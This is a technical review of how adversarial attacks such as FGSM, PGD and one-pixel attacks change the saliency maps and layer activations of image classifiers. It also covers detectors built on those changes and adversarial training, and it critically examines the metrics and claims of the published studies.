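Kotyan and Vargas made these maps to test a hypothesis from *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, by Vargas and Su. The hypothesis is that adversarial examples exist because the perturbation creates conflicting saliency. A changed pixel alters the responses of the filters that cover it, and this change either dies out or grows as it passes through the layers. If it grows, the hypothesis predicts that a second region of the image will compete with the object for influence over the label, which can divert the network enough to make it misclassify the image.

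Vargas and Su had also found that when a one-pixel attack succeeds, changing a nearby pixel often works too. This suggests that the attack acts on a small patch of the image rather than one uniquely vulnerable point, as one would expect from filters that cover several pixels.

The pixel-attack examples fit the hypothesis fairly well. The wrong class's maps become bright near the changed pixels, while the true class's maps stay on the object, so two regions seem to support two labels. The PGD examples fit less well. Kotyan and Vargas write that PGD keeps the region of interest and changes the activations inside it, which leaves no second region to compete with the first. They still count the spread-out saliency as support. The hypothesis is hard to prove wrong if it is supported both when the map moves and when it stays in place but blurs.

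Kotyan and Vargas say the distorted saliency "proves" that perturbations divert attention. Their evidence is a set of overlays with five attacked images per figure, and they include no control in which a random pixel is changed. The first layer's filters respond strongly to a pixel with an extreme colour, as they do to an edge, so the pixel might be bright in a guided back-propagation map even if it had no effect on the label.

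A stronger test would reset the feature maps in the second region to their clean values. If that region causes the error, this should restore the correct label, and resetting an equally large region elsewhere should not. Repeating the test with PGD would show whether the error under PGD depends on any one region.

### Five face classifiers and a number for the change

*Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* replaces the example images with an average over a test set. The researchers took five networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained the final layers to recognise 50 people from VGGFace2, a dataset of 3.31 million face photographs. They attacked the test photographs with FGSM at budgets of 0.01, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. For the measurements, they computed the perturbations on ResNet50 and gave the same attacked photographs to all five networks.

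They compared each clean heatmap with its attacked counterpart by turning the structural similarity index into a dissimilarity, then averaged over the $N$ test images:

$$\mathrm{NISSIM}_i = \frac{1-\mathrm{SSIM}_i}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{MOD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{NISSIM}_i$$

NISSIM stands for normalized inverted structural similarity index, and MOD stands for mean observed dissimilarity. Identical heatmaps score 0. Unrelated heatmaps have an SSIM near 0 and score about 0.5, so the practical upper end of the scale is 0.5 rather than 1.

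The table lists the accuracies for photographs without the paper's extra preprocessing step.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, budget 0.01 | Accuracy, budget 0.1 | MOD, budget 0.01 | MOD, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.9% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| ResNet50 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 70.6% | 0.128 | 0.292 |
| ResNet101 | 90.9% | 92.2% | 61.8% | 0.085 | 0.262 |
| Inception v3 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 25.3% | 0.161 | 0.296 |
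| Xception | 92.6% | 92.6% | 56.4% | 0.162 | 0.280 |

The researchers conclude that this dissimilarity is why the networks fail under attack, but the results at the smallest budget, 0.01, are strong evidence against that. No network's accuracy fell by more than 0.4 percentage points, and both ResNets became slightly more accurate. The average MOD over the five networks was already 0.127, about half of its value at the largest budget, 0.251. Much of the change in the heatmaps therefore came from perturbations that barely affected accuracy.

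MOD and accuracy aren't closely related at the larger budgets either. At 0.1, ResNet50 and Inception v3 had nearly the same MOD, but ResNet50 classified 71% of the photographs correctly and Inception v3 only 25%. Between 0.075 and 0.1, Inception v3 lost another ten points of accuracy while its MOD stayed at about 0.296. The researchers interpret such differences as evidence that deep networks cope better with a given shift than wide ones do. The differences could equally mean that MOD is a poor indicator of whether a network will fail.

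VGG16 had the smallest shift at the largest budget and kept nearly all its accuracy. The researchers call it the most stable of the five networks, but the perturbations came from ResNet50 and may have transferred poorly to VGG16. An attack computed on VGG16 could give a different ranking. The five architectures also produce heatmap grids of different sizes, which affects SSIM and makes comparisons between networks less reliable than comparisons between budgets on one network.

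The researchers measure stability with a third quantity, VID (variation in dissimilarity), which amounts to the standard deviation of the dissimilarity across budgets. VID is 0.011 for VGG16 and 0.063 for ResNet50 when calculated from the MOD values for the four budgets. A low value means only that the dissimilarity hardly depends on the budget, so a network whose heatmaps changed completely at a budget of 0.01 and stayed that way would have a VID of zero.

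MOD also combines photographs on which the attack succeeded with those on which it failed. The published accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 296 photographs, of which VGG16 still classified 266 correctly at the largest attack budget. Most of VGG16's MOD therefore comes from photographs on which the attack failed.

The researchers don't state which class they computed the heatmaps for. They write that they had to remove the last classification layer to get the gradients, so it is unclear which score Grad-CAM started from. If it was the predicted class's score, part of the shift at the larger budgets comes from the change in predicted class. At a budget of 0.01, so few labels changed that the dissimilarity must come almost entirely from the images.

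They also made heatmaps for every layer of each network for a single face, this time using attacks computed from that network's own gradients. ResNet101's heatmaps changed relatively little. In Inception v3, which responded more to the forehead than to the face as a whole, bright and dark regions sometimes swapped places. In Xception, some bright regions expanded and parts of the background lit up. The researchers found no way to predict from an attacked image how its heatmap would change.

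### A student comparison on CIFAR-10

The only measured comparison on CIFAR-10 covered here comes from an unreviewed student project at the University of Toronto. In *Analyzing the Effect of Adversarial Inputs on Saliency Maps*, Liu, Liu and Hosseini fine-tuned AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked the whole test set with FGSM. In the targeted version, they perturbed each image toward every possible class, with a perturbation budget of 0.4. They compared the maps from before and after the attack using rank correlation, SSIM, and the correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients, which describe edge directions.

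| Method | Rank correlation | SSIM | Correlation of gradient histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.29 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Guided back-propagation | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is the best of the three at detecting attacks, because its maps changed most. But they computed each map for the class the network predicted, so a successful attack changed both the image and the class being mapped. Grad-CAM's weights depend directly on the class, while guided back-propagation tends to give similar maps for different classes. The ranking may therefore reflect how much each method responds to a change of class. A detector would also need the clean image for comparison, which a defender doesn't have.

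The budget is also far larger than is common. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.4 is 102 steps on the 255-step scale, compared with the usual 8. If the students first divided the values by a standard deviation of about 0.25, the budget is still around 25 steps. They report that the perturbation becomes more visible as the budget grows.

SmoothGrad's row shows a weakness of SSIM. The maps before and after the attack have an SSIM of 0.999, which would normally mean they are nearly identical, but their rank correlation is only 0.29. Large faint areas in the maps could explain the discrepancy, because they inflate SSIM.

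In one of their examples, which is more useful than the averages, the network still labelled a ship "ship" at a budget of 0.2, but all three maps changed noticeably. The target class was the same, so the change can't come from switching classes. At a budget of 0.6, the label became "frog" and the maps changed more. The face classifiers showed the same pattern at their smallest budget, where the heatmaps changed before the labels did.

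### Heatmaps in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still print clean and attacked heatmaps side by side, mostly to illustrate a new attack or defence. In *ANROT-HELANet*, Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025) propose a robust classifier that learns new classes from a few examples. To motivate it, they show photographs of a fire, a flood and a traffic accident under increasing attack budgets. The heatmap for the fire gradually drifts from the flames and smoke to areas without fire, and they describe similar drift for the other two. They call the effect drastic even at a budget of 0.05.

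This is the clearest description of a heatmap moving off its object, though it uses only one picture per type of disaster. The heatmap drifts gradually, which suggests that the shift isn't only the jump from the map for the true class to the map for the wrong one when the prediction changes. However, the budget of 0.05 is about 13 steps on the 255-step scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the figure has no comparison with random noise of the same strength.

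*STROKE* has the other recent examples of heatmaps moving away, on ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. Its strokes are thin bars, typically 24 by 2 pixels, that cover about 2% of the picture, or around 20 bars on a photograph 224 pixels wide. The bars can hide parts of the object and create strong new edges elsewhere, and either effect could move a heatmap. The researchers also attacked CIFAR-10 images, with strokes nominally covering about 5% of each image, and fooled a ResNet-50 on all 500 test images, but they print heatmaps only for ImageNet.

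Jiang and colleagues, whose attack adds a background object, used heatmaps and also tested whether the classifier depended on that object. They took 1,130 successfully attacked images and painted the added object white, leaving the main subject untouched. The network no longer predicted the attacker's class in 597 of them (52.8%). The added object was therefore important in roughly half of the attacks, though a white patch is itself unusual in an image and may have caused some of the changes.

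In the other 533 cases, the attack still worked without the added object. Evidence for the wrong class must have remained elsewhere, perhaps on the subject or spread over the background. A heatmap that peaked on the added object would have suggested the wrong explanation for many of these pictures. The result also shows that a classifier's evidence can differ from what people notice. In a survey of 5,400 attacked pictures from the same project, for all but two pictures, most annotators picked the original subject as the main content.

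### Does the heatmap move off the object?

Attacks generally do not move the heatmap from the object to the changed pixels. They often do when they put something conspicuous in one place, such as a changed pixel, a painted bar or an added object, and the heatmap is computed for the incorrectly predicted class. Even then, Kotyan and Vargas found that the heatmap sometimes moved away from the changed pixels. For PGD, their predicted-class heatmaps stayed on the object. In the face classifiers, FGSM produced several kinds of change, including bright regions that grew or shrank without leaving the face.

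The rule holds less well for the true class. The pixel attack hardly moved that class's heatmap, and both animals stayed highlighted in Selvaraju and colleagues' attacked photograph of a cat and a dog. On CIFAR-10, PGD broke up the true-class heatmap rather than moving it to a new place.

CIFAR-10 is also a poor dataset for deciding the question by eye. The object often fills much of the frame, and the peak of an 8 by 8 or 4 by 4 heatmap has few positions it can move to. On the 4 by 4 grid, a shift of one cell is a quarter of the image's width, so it can look large in an overlay even when only a few values have changed.

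None of the figures above comes with a measurement of how much of the heatmap lies on the object. That share is simple to compute. If $O$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object and $m$ is a heatmap without negative values, it is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in O} m_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}}$$

For a cat that covers a third of the image, a completely even heatmap has a share of 0.33. If the share is 0.8 on the clean image, 0.75 after random noise and 0.35 after an attack, the attack has either spread the heatmap out or moved part of it away from the cat. A share of 0.1 would mean that the heatmap is now weaker, on average, on the cat than on the background. CIFAR-10 has no object outlines, but Kim and colleagues' experiment with 100 marked images suggests that marking a modest sample is practical. Until someone reports such numbers for several attacks and a fixed target class, the safest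 general statement about CIFAR-10 is that attacks change heatmaps, sometimes without changing the label.

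## Layer-by-layer responses and the detectors built on them

Most of the heatmaps compared so far come from the last convolutional layer, so they show the result of an attack but not how it developed. Measurements at earlier layers can show where a change of a few steps in pixel value becomes large enough to flip the label. Researchers have also used these measurements to build detectors, programs that try to tell attacked images from clean ones.

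### How a small change grows or fades

A 3 by 3 filter covers each pixel from nine positions as it slides over the image, so changing one pixel changes up to nine cells in each feature map of the first layer. A second such layer widens the affected patch to 5 by 5 cells, and after five layers it is 11 by 11. Pooling spreads the change faster because each cell then covers a larger part of the image.

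Whether the change also gets stronger depends on the weights. Suppose 64 feature maps have each changed by 0.01 around some position, and a 3 × 3 filter in the next layer has weights of size 0.05. The filter computes a weighted sum of 9 × 64 = 576 values. If the signs of the changes match the signs of the weights, the sum changes by 576 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.29, or 29 times the change in each input. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically changes by only 0.012. The growth from matching signs is the effect in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, and it can repeat at every layer of a deep network.

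ReLUs and pooling can also stop a change. If the input to a ReLU rises from −3 to −1, the output stays at 0. Max pooling removes a change in any cell that is the largest in its window neither before nor after the attack. But a ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to its output, so a change can get past a block even when the block's filters suppress it.

The most direct way to see how an attack changes a CNN's response at each layer is to subtract the attacked image's feature maps from the clean image's. But each layer in the first stage of ResNet-20 alone has 16 channels of 1,024 cells, so researchers need to summarise the differences.

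### Propagation maps of one-pixel attacks

*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* summarises each layer in a single picture, which Vargas and Su call a propagation map. It shows the largest difference over all channels at each position:

$$PM_i = \max_k\left(FM_{i,k} - FM^{\text{adv}}_{i,k}\right)$$

$FM_{i,k}$ is feature map $k$ of layer $i$ for the clean image, and $FM^{\text{adv}}_{i,k}$ is the same feature map for the attacked image. Another version averages over the channels instead of taking the maximum. The colour scale runs up to the largest value in the clean feature maps, so a bright spot marks a change about as large as the layer's strongest normal response.

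The printed formula would miss any channel whose response rises. In the earlier pixel-attack example, the snout response in the top right went from 0 to 6 and the ear response there stayed at 0. The differences are −6 and 0, so the maximum is 0 and the map is blank where the attack acted. Vargas and Su describe their results as absolute differences, so their program probably took absolute values before finding the maximum. Anyone repeating the method would need to do the same.

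In a successful attack on a CIFAR ResNet, the change in the network's response started small and local, then spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. The maximum change rose and fell across the layers, while the average stayed roughly level because the change was concentrated in a few channels.

Vargas and Su then moved the changed pixel to places where the attack failed. On a cat image, the pixel's effect had almost disappeared by the last layer. On a horse image, the effect at that layer was at least as strong as in the successful attack, but the network still classified the image as a horse, though its confidence fell from 99% to 52%. The effect was similarly strong on an airplane image, where confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

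Of 1,000 attacks, 318 succeeded, and their average propagation maps looked much like those of the 682 that failed. The failed attacks tended to lie farther from the centre of the image and to spread more evenly. The average size of the difference in each layer did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

This makes sense for a ResNet, because the last layer's weights decide which changes matter. If $F^k$ is the average of feature map $k$, the attack changes dog's lead over cat by

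$$\Delta(z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}}) = \sum_k \left(w^{\text{dog}}_k - w^{\text{cat}}_k\right)\Delta F^k$$

In the two-channel example, the ear and snout channels average 1 and 0.5 on the clean photograph, and cat leads by 1.5. Raising both averages by 1 raises both logits by 1, so cat still leads by 1.5. Raising only the snout average by 0.6 puts dog ahead by 0.3. A propagation map would be brighter for the first change because it is larger, even though only the second changes the predicted class.

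The position of the pixel clearly matters, because changing a random pixel usually fails even though the change may spread as far as a successful one. Vargas and Su attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and succeeded on 33% of them with a ResNet. When they applied the same colour change to a different pixel in each successfully attacked image, the success rate was 3.1% for a random pixel and 31.3% for one of the eight neighbouring pixels. For LeNet, an older and much smaller network, the corresponding rates were 4.9% and 33.1%.

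### Which channels respond

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) compared channels by averaging each feature map over all positions. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and computed these averages for the 512 feature maps before the final layer, using both the clean test images and copies attacked with 20-step PGD.

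In the normally trained networks, the attacked images generally had higher averages. Bai and colleagues describe this as a signal-boosting effect that builds up from layer to layer. The choice of attack may explain part of this effect. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, and raising the wrong class's activations is an easy way to do that. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes might produce a smaller effect.

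They also counted how often each channel was active on images of one class. A channel counted as active if its average exceeded a threshold, such as 1% of the largest value among the 512 channels. Clean images activated some channels almost always and others rarely. Attacked images activated the rarely used channels more often and the frequently used ones less often, which made the counts more even. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in other classes and concluded that attacks activate redundant channels that contribute little to the correct prediction.

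The pattern could also arise without any unusual activations. Suppose each class has its own channel, and an attack makes the network classify 500 of 1,000 airplane images as birds and the other 500 as ships. The airplane channel is active on all 1,000 clean images, and the bird and ship channels are active on none of them. On the attacked images, the bird and ship channels are each active 500 times. The counts are more even, but each attacked image activates the same channel as an ordinary bird or ship. To rule this out, a researcher could compare the attacked airplane images with clean images of the classes the network assigned to them.

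Adversarial training brought the average responses to clean and attacked images closer together, mainly by lowering the responses to attacked images. *CIFS* (2021) reports a similar alignment, in which channels that support the correct class respond more strongly to attacked images and channels that count against it respond less. But Bai and colleagues still found more than a hundred channels that were rarely active on clean images and became active under attack.

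Channel averages and heatmaps lose different information. The two attacks in the earlier worked example had the same channel averages, although one left the snout response on the carpet and the other put it on the cat's ears. A heatmap distinguishes the two attacks, but it can't show which channels changed because it adds them together.

### Heatmaps at earlier layers

The finer grid of an earlier layer might show where the perturbation enters, but Grad-CAM works poorly on such layers because it gives each channel a single weight. In the first stage of a CIFAR ResNet, that weight is the average of 1,024 gradients that may differ in size and sign.

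If positive and negative gradients nearly cancel, a tiny change can reverse the whole channel. Take an edge channel with an activation of 1 in all four cells of a small grid:

| | Gradients in the four cells | Grad-CAM weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.40, −0.30, −0.05, 0 | 0.0125 |
| Attacked image | 0.30, −0.30, −0.05, 0 | −0.0125 |

The activations are the same in both images, and only one gradient has changed, by a quarter. Yet in Grad-CAM, the attack changes every cell's contribution to the class from positive to negative. If this were the only channel, the ReLU would turn a uniformly bright heatmap blank. HiResCAM and LayerCAM weight each cell by its own gradient, so they would show only the first cell changing, from 0.40 to 0.30.

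A large change in an early layer's Grad-CAM heatmap can therefore come from averaging rather than from a large change in the layer. This matters for studies that use Grad-CAM at every layer to find where an attack takes effect.

### VGG-16 under adversarial and random noise

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023) used cosine similarity to compare VGG-16's heatmaps for original and altered ImageNet photographs at all 13 convolutional layers. They created the attacks with DLFuzz, a testing tool that searches for perturbations that change the label and activate as many neurons as possible. For each perturbation, they also drew Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation.

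In most layers, the heatmaps changed more under the attack than under the noise, and they changed more in deep layers than in shallow ones. The first layers of the fourth and fifth blocks had the lowest similarities, and Renkhoff and colleagues call these two layers especially vulnerable.

Most heatmap comparisons lack such a noise control. But the attacked photographs changed label and the noisy ones usually didn't. If the program drew each heatmap for the predicted class, the heatmaps in an attacked pair differ partly because they are for different classes, which isn't true of most noisy pairs. The paper doesn't state which class the heatmaps are for, and its formula doesn't settle the question. The formula uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights, which isn't Grad-CAM's formula.

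They call a layer "compromised" if the attacked heatmap is less similar to the original than the median noisy heatmap is. By this definition, harmless noise compromises each layer half of the time, or 6.5 of the 13 layers on average. In a shorter 2022 conference version, Renkhoff and colleagues used 93 adversarial examples from 1,000 images and put the chance of compromising a layer at 40% for the tool's standard strength and 80% for double strength. The 40% is below the 50% expected from noise alone, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that attacks disturb most layers more than noise does.

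Their conclusion that an attack needs to compromise only a few layers is also weaker than it sounds, because the number of compromised layers reveals little about what caused the error. Some adversarial examples changed the label without compromising any layer, while a typical noisy photograph kept its label with six or seven layers compromised. In the longer version, perturbations at a quarter of the standard strength changed the heatmaps about as much as perturbations at four times that strength, and the paper doesn't explain why.

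### Detecting attacks from the entropy of a saliency map

A detector has no clean version of the image to compare against, so it has to judge whether a single image's activations or maps look normal. Its detection rate is the share of attacked images it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags.

In *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps*, Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann (2022) built a detector on the observation that attacked images tend to have broader saliency maps than clean ones.

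1. Run the image through the network and keep the activations of the last convolutional layer.
2. Send these activations back to the pixels with guided back-propagation, and convert the resulting map to shades of grey.
3. Divide the map into patches of 3 by 3 pixels and compute the entropy of each patch, $S = -\sum_{i,j} h(i,j)\log_2 h(i,j)$, where $h$ is the patch's normalised histogram.
4. Average the entropies of all patches, and flag the image if the result is above a threshold.

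Entropy measures how varied a patch is. If we read $h$ as the share of pixels with each grey level, a black patch has an entropy of 0, a patch with one odd pixel has 0.50, and a patch with nine different greys has 3.17. A map that is bright only on the object leaves many patches black, so its average entropy is low. The average rises when the response spreads into the background.

The map starts from activations rather than a class score, so it has no target class, and a change in the predicted label alone can't change it.

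Amirian and colleagues tested the detector on VGG19 with photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The gradient attack in the table takes a single step that lowers the true class's confidence. DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The boundary attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original.

| Attack | Images | Attacks that changed the label | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
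|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50,014 | 92.5% | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| Gradient attack | 50,014 | 49.9% | 92.2% | 95.4% |
| One-pixel attack | 50,014 | 62.0% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| DeepFool | 47,858 | 60.6% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| Boundary attack | 4,013 | 94.0% | 93.4% | 96.0% |

Amirian and colleagues suggest that the detector works best on the attacks that change the network's confidence most, namely FGSM and the boundary attack. The table supports this only for FGSM. DeepFool changed the confidence much less than the boundary attack did, yet the detector detected it slightly more often.

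It is also unclear whether the detection rates include the attacks that failed. If they do, the detector responds to the perturbation whether or not it causes an error. The paper doesn't include a test with random noise of the same strength, which would help answer this because noise can also spread a saliency map.

Even a false positive rate of 1% can be too high in practice. If 100 out of 100,000 images are FGSM attacks, the detector flags about 95 of them along with 999 clean images, so fewer than one in eleven flagged images is an attack.

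These results may not carry over to CIFAR-10. The average covers tens of thousands of overlapping patches in a 224 by 224 photograph, but only 900 in a CIFAR image. Saliency maps of clean CIFAR images also tend to extend into the background, which would make a broad response less unusual.

### NoiseCAM

In *NoiseCAM*, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) built two detectors on their group's VGG-16 study, again for ImageNet photographs attacked with DLFuzz. One detector measures how far the heatmap deviates from what noise would cause. It has no clean image to compare against, so it makes a substitute.

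1. Compress the image with principal component analysis, a method that keeps its main patterns, so that 99% of the information remains.
2. Subtract this cleaned version from the image, and treat the remainder as noise.
3. Draw at least 50 samples of Gaussian noise with the same statistics, and add each to the cleaned version.
4. Compute the heatmaps of the cleaned version and the noisy copies at the first layer of the fifth block, and record how much they usually differ.
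5. Flag the image if its own heatmap differs by more than that.

The other detector, NoiseCAM itself, combines two heatmaps from VGG-16's third convolutional layer. Both explain the class that the network predicts. Grad-CAM++ supplies one weight $w_k$ for each channel, and LayerCAM supplies one weight for each cell, the positive part of its gradient $g^k_{ij}$. NoiseCAM subtracts the second from the first and uses the difference to weight the activations:

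$$M_{\text{noise}}(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big(w_k - \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\big)A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

A clustering program then groups neighbouring bright cells, and the detector flags the image if it finds more than three groups.

Tan and colleagues reason that the channel-weighted map contains the object's details and the perturbation, while the cell-weighted map contains only the details, so subtracting the second from the first leaves the perturbation. But when an attack succeeds, the predicted class is the wrong one, and the gradient is likely to be positive wherever the perturbation supports that class. The cell-weighted map, which LayerCAM produces, would then keep part of the perturbation too.

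The printed formula has another problem, because Grad-CAM++ sums its weights over all positions. For a feature map with 100 active cells, each with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.01, the Grad-CAM++ weight is 0.33, and subtracting the LayerCAM weight of 0.01 hardly changes it. The layer used here has 12,544 cells, so the imbalance could be even greater. The result would be close to an ordinary Grad-CAM++ map, yet the published examples show blank maps for clean and noisy images. The program may well rescale the weights before subtracting, and a reader would need to know how it does this to reproduce the method.

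Tan and colleagues report that NoiseCAM was more accurate overall than the deviation detector, but they give no error rates in the text. They also report that the deviation detector had a higher true negative rate, so it wrongly flagged fewer unattacked images. This qualifies their claim that NoiseCAM doesn't respond to random noise. DLFuzz deliberately activates many neurons, so its attacks may be easier to detect inside the network than those from PGD or DeepFool.

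### Are the layer outputs clearly different?

Detectors built on a network's layer activations rely on an attacked image producing clearly different activations from a clean one. Aldahdooh and colleagues call this "a true assumption". It must be true in one sense, because a network with fixed weights can't give two images different labels unless their activations differ somewhere.

But for a detector to work, an attacked image's activations must differ from those of clean images in general, not just from those of the same image before the attack. Both attacks in the two-channel example gave the ear and snout channels averages of 0.5 and 1. If an ordinary photograph of a dog produced the same averages, which is possible, no detector that uses only those averages could tell it from the attacked cat. A detector that uses the full feature maps or an earlier layer might still succeed.

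The same review tested eight detectors against 18 combinations of white-box attack and budget on CIFAR-10. The classifier was a small CNN with 89.11% accuracy on clean images. The first two number columns are averages over all 18 combinations, and the last two give results for single attacks.

| Detector | What it examines | Detected | False positives | PGD, budget 8/255 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
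| NIC | Every layer, and how predictions change between layers | 78.7% | 10.1% | 100% | 84.9% |
| LID | Distances to neighbouring images in the layers | 67.1% | 10.0% | 94.4% | 63.6% |
| SFAD | Three late layers, with classifiers that can abstain | 51.7% | 10.9% | 29.5% | 89.6% |
| NSS | Statistics of the pixels | 47.9% | 6.6% | 57.1% | 50.2% |
| KD+BU | Closeness to known features, and uncertainty | 46.3% | 3.9% | 92.3% | 54.0% |
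| Feature squeezing | Change in output after simplifying the image | 43.9% | 5.1% | 8.2% | 39.2% |
| DNR | Confidence of classifiers on three late layers | 27.2% | 10.0% | 11.3% | 30.2% |
| MagNet | Error when another network reconstructs the image | 10.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 57.3% |

The detectors that compare features from several layers have averages from 27.2% (DNR) to 78.7% (NIC). MagNet, which examines the image instead of the layers, averages 10.1%. The ranking isn't entirely fair, because NIC wrongly flags thirteen times as many clean images as MagNet does. The averages also depend on which attacks the review included.

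No detector did well against every attack. NIC caught all the PGD attacks in the table but only 43.6% of FGSM attacks with the same perturbation budget. SFAD did better against FGSM, catching 67.9% of those attacks and 29.5% of the PGD attacks.

Some detectors flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. DNR flagged 4.3% of images attacked with BIM at a budget of 8/255, compared with 10% of clean images. Feature squeezing flagged 0.2% of images attacked with PGD at 16/255, compared with 5.1% of clean images. DNR flags images when confidence is low, but these attacks tend to make the network very confident of the wrong class. The activations differ from normal ones, but in a direction that DNR is less likely to flag.

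The strongest evidence against a general signature comes from attacks computed on a substitute network. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a second classifier that differed only by an extra dropout layer, attacked it, and gave the resulting images to the original classifier. For PGD at 8/255, LID's detection rate fell from 94.4% to 2.8% and KD+BU's from 92.3% to 1.9%. NSS, which uses only pixels, fell much less, from 57.1% to 51.4%. The pixels still carried traces of PGD, but those that LID and KD+BU rely on had almost disappeared. These two detectors did badly even though they had been trained on examples of PGD, an advantage that a defender facing an unknown attack wouldn't have.

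Detection was easier on the handwritten digits of MNIST than on CIFAR, with MNIST averages from 53.0% to 99.8%. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that this is because CIFAR images are noisier, CIFAR networks are too complex, or some attacks barely change the important regions. They had chosen a small CIFAR network to avoid complexity, so their results weaken the second explanation. The MNIST attacks were also allowed larger perturbations, which probably made them easier to detect.

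In all these tests, the attacker knew nothing about the detector. An attacker who does know about it can try to evade it as well as fool the classifier, and *GraphRectify* (2026) stresses that evaluations must include such attacks.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors still check the layers for traces of an attack. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) records the typical path that each class's features take through the layers of a CIFAR network, and uses these paths to detect attacks among 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked test images. Comparing paths could expose an image whose features resemble a cat's in the early layers and a dog's in the late ones, even if its final activations look normal for a dog.

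Other detectors use the network's output. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slides a mask over a CIFAR-10 image and measures how much the network's confidence varies. The idea is that covering part of an attacked image disturbs the prediction more than covering part of a clean one. The tests used 1,800 clean images and 200 images from each of nine attacks. The method needs many runs of the network per image, but no access to its layers.

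A common baseline for layer-based detectors is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features $f$ lie from the average $\mu_c$ of class $c$:

$$d_c(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary, alone and together. A change of 0.5 is small for a feature whose standard deviation is 1 but large for one whose standard deviation is 0.1. With 512 features, $\Sigma$ has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate, so errors are likely unless there are many training images.

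*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares a new detector with this baseline, mainly on ResNets and DenseNets. The detector matched or beat existing methods on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and BIM. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it did worse than the standard Mahalanobis method under DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which also looks for a small perturbation. According to the paper, this is probably because the detector's covariance estimates become unstable with so many features and classes.

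The inventors of one of the detectors ran that comparison, and all four attacks date from 2017 or earlier. The results suggest that detection works best on a small dataset with attacks that change every pixel by a fixed amount, and that subtler attacks are still hard to detect. The 2021 review covers more detectors and attacks, but its rates are for older methods and shouldn't be taken as rates for current ones.

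A detector that uses activations also depends on the network it was built for. Channel 40 may respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another, so a threshold learned on the first has no obvious meaning for the second. *GraphRectify* tries to transfer the structure of a detector between networks, using graphs to represent the relations among activations.

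## Maps of adversarially trained networks

Unlike adding a detector, adversarial training changes the classifier's weights so that fewer attacks succeed. This also changes its saliency maps, which usually become sparser (fewer pixels are bright) and follow the object's outline more closely. Theory now explains the sparsity fairly well for simple models, but it explains less well why the bright pixels lie on the object.

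### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst attacked copy of each image that the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training combines an inner maximization, in which the attacker perturbs the image to increase the loss, with an outer minimization, in which the trainer adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss. A program can't find the exact maximum, so it approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

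1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD on them against the current network.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the true labels.
3. Shift the weights to lower that loss.
4. Attack the next batch from scratch, because the weights have changed.

With 40 PGD steps, each weight update takes 41 backward passes instead of one.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The ordinary network had 94.52% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The network adversarially trained with the same budget had 86.27% accuracy on clean images and 44.81% under PGD.

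The training objective does not include saliency maps, so the change in them was a surprise. Tsipras and colleagues reported it in 2018 and, according to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019), called it an "unexpected benefit" of robustness. Tsipras and colleagues also found that large perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks made an image resemble the wrong class. In an example from the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), an attack towards "dog" looks like noise for an ordinary network but adds recognisable features of a dog for an adversarially trained one. The changes in the maps and the perturbations are consistent with each other, because the attack follows much the same gradients that the map displays.

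Most of this early evidence consisted of pictures judged by eye. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020), for example, shows less noisy maps for CIFAR-10 after a different kind of robust training.

### Alignment between an image and its gradient

Etmann and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They started from a linear classifier with two classes, where the sign of the score $x^\top z$ decides the label and the gradient is $z$ for every image. The smallest change, in Euclidean length, that flips the label is

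$$\rho(x) = \frac{|x^\top z|}{\|z\|}$$

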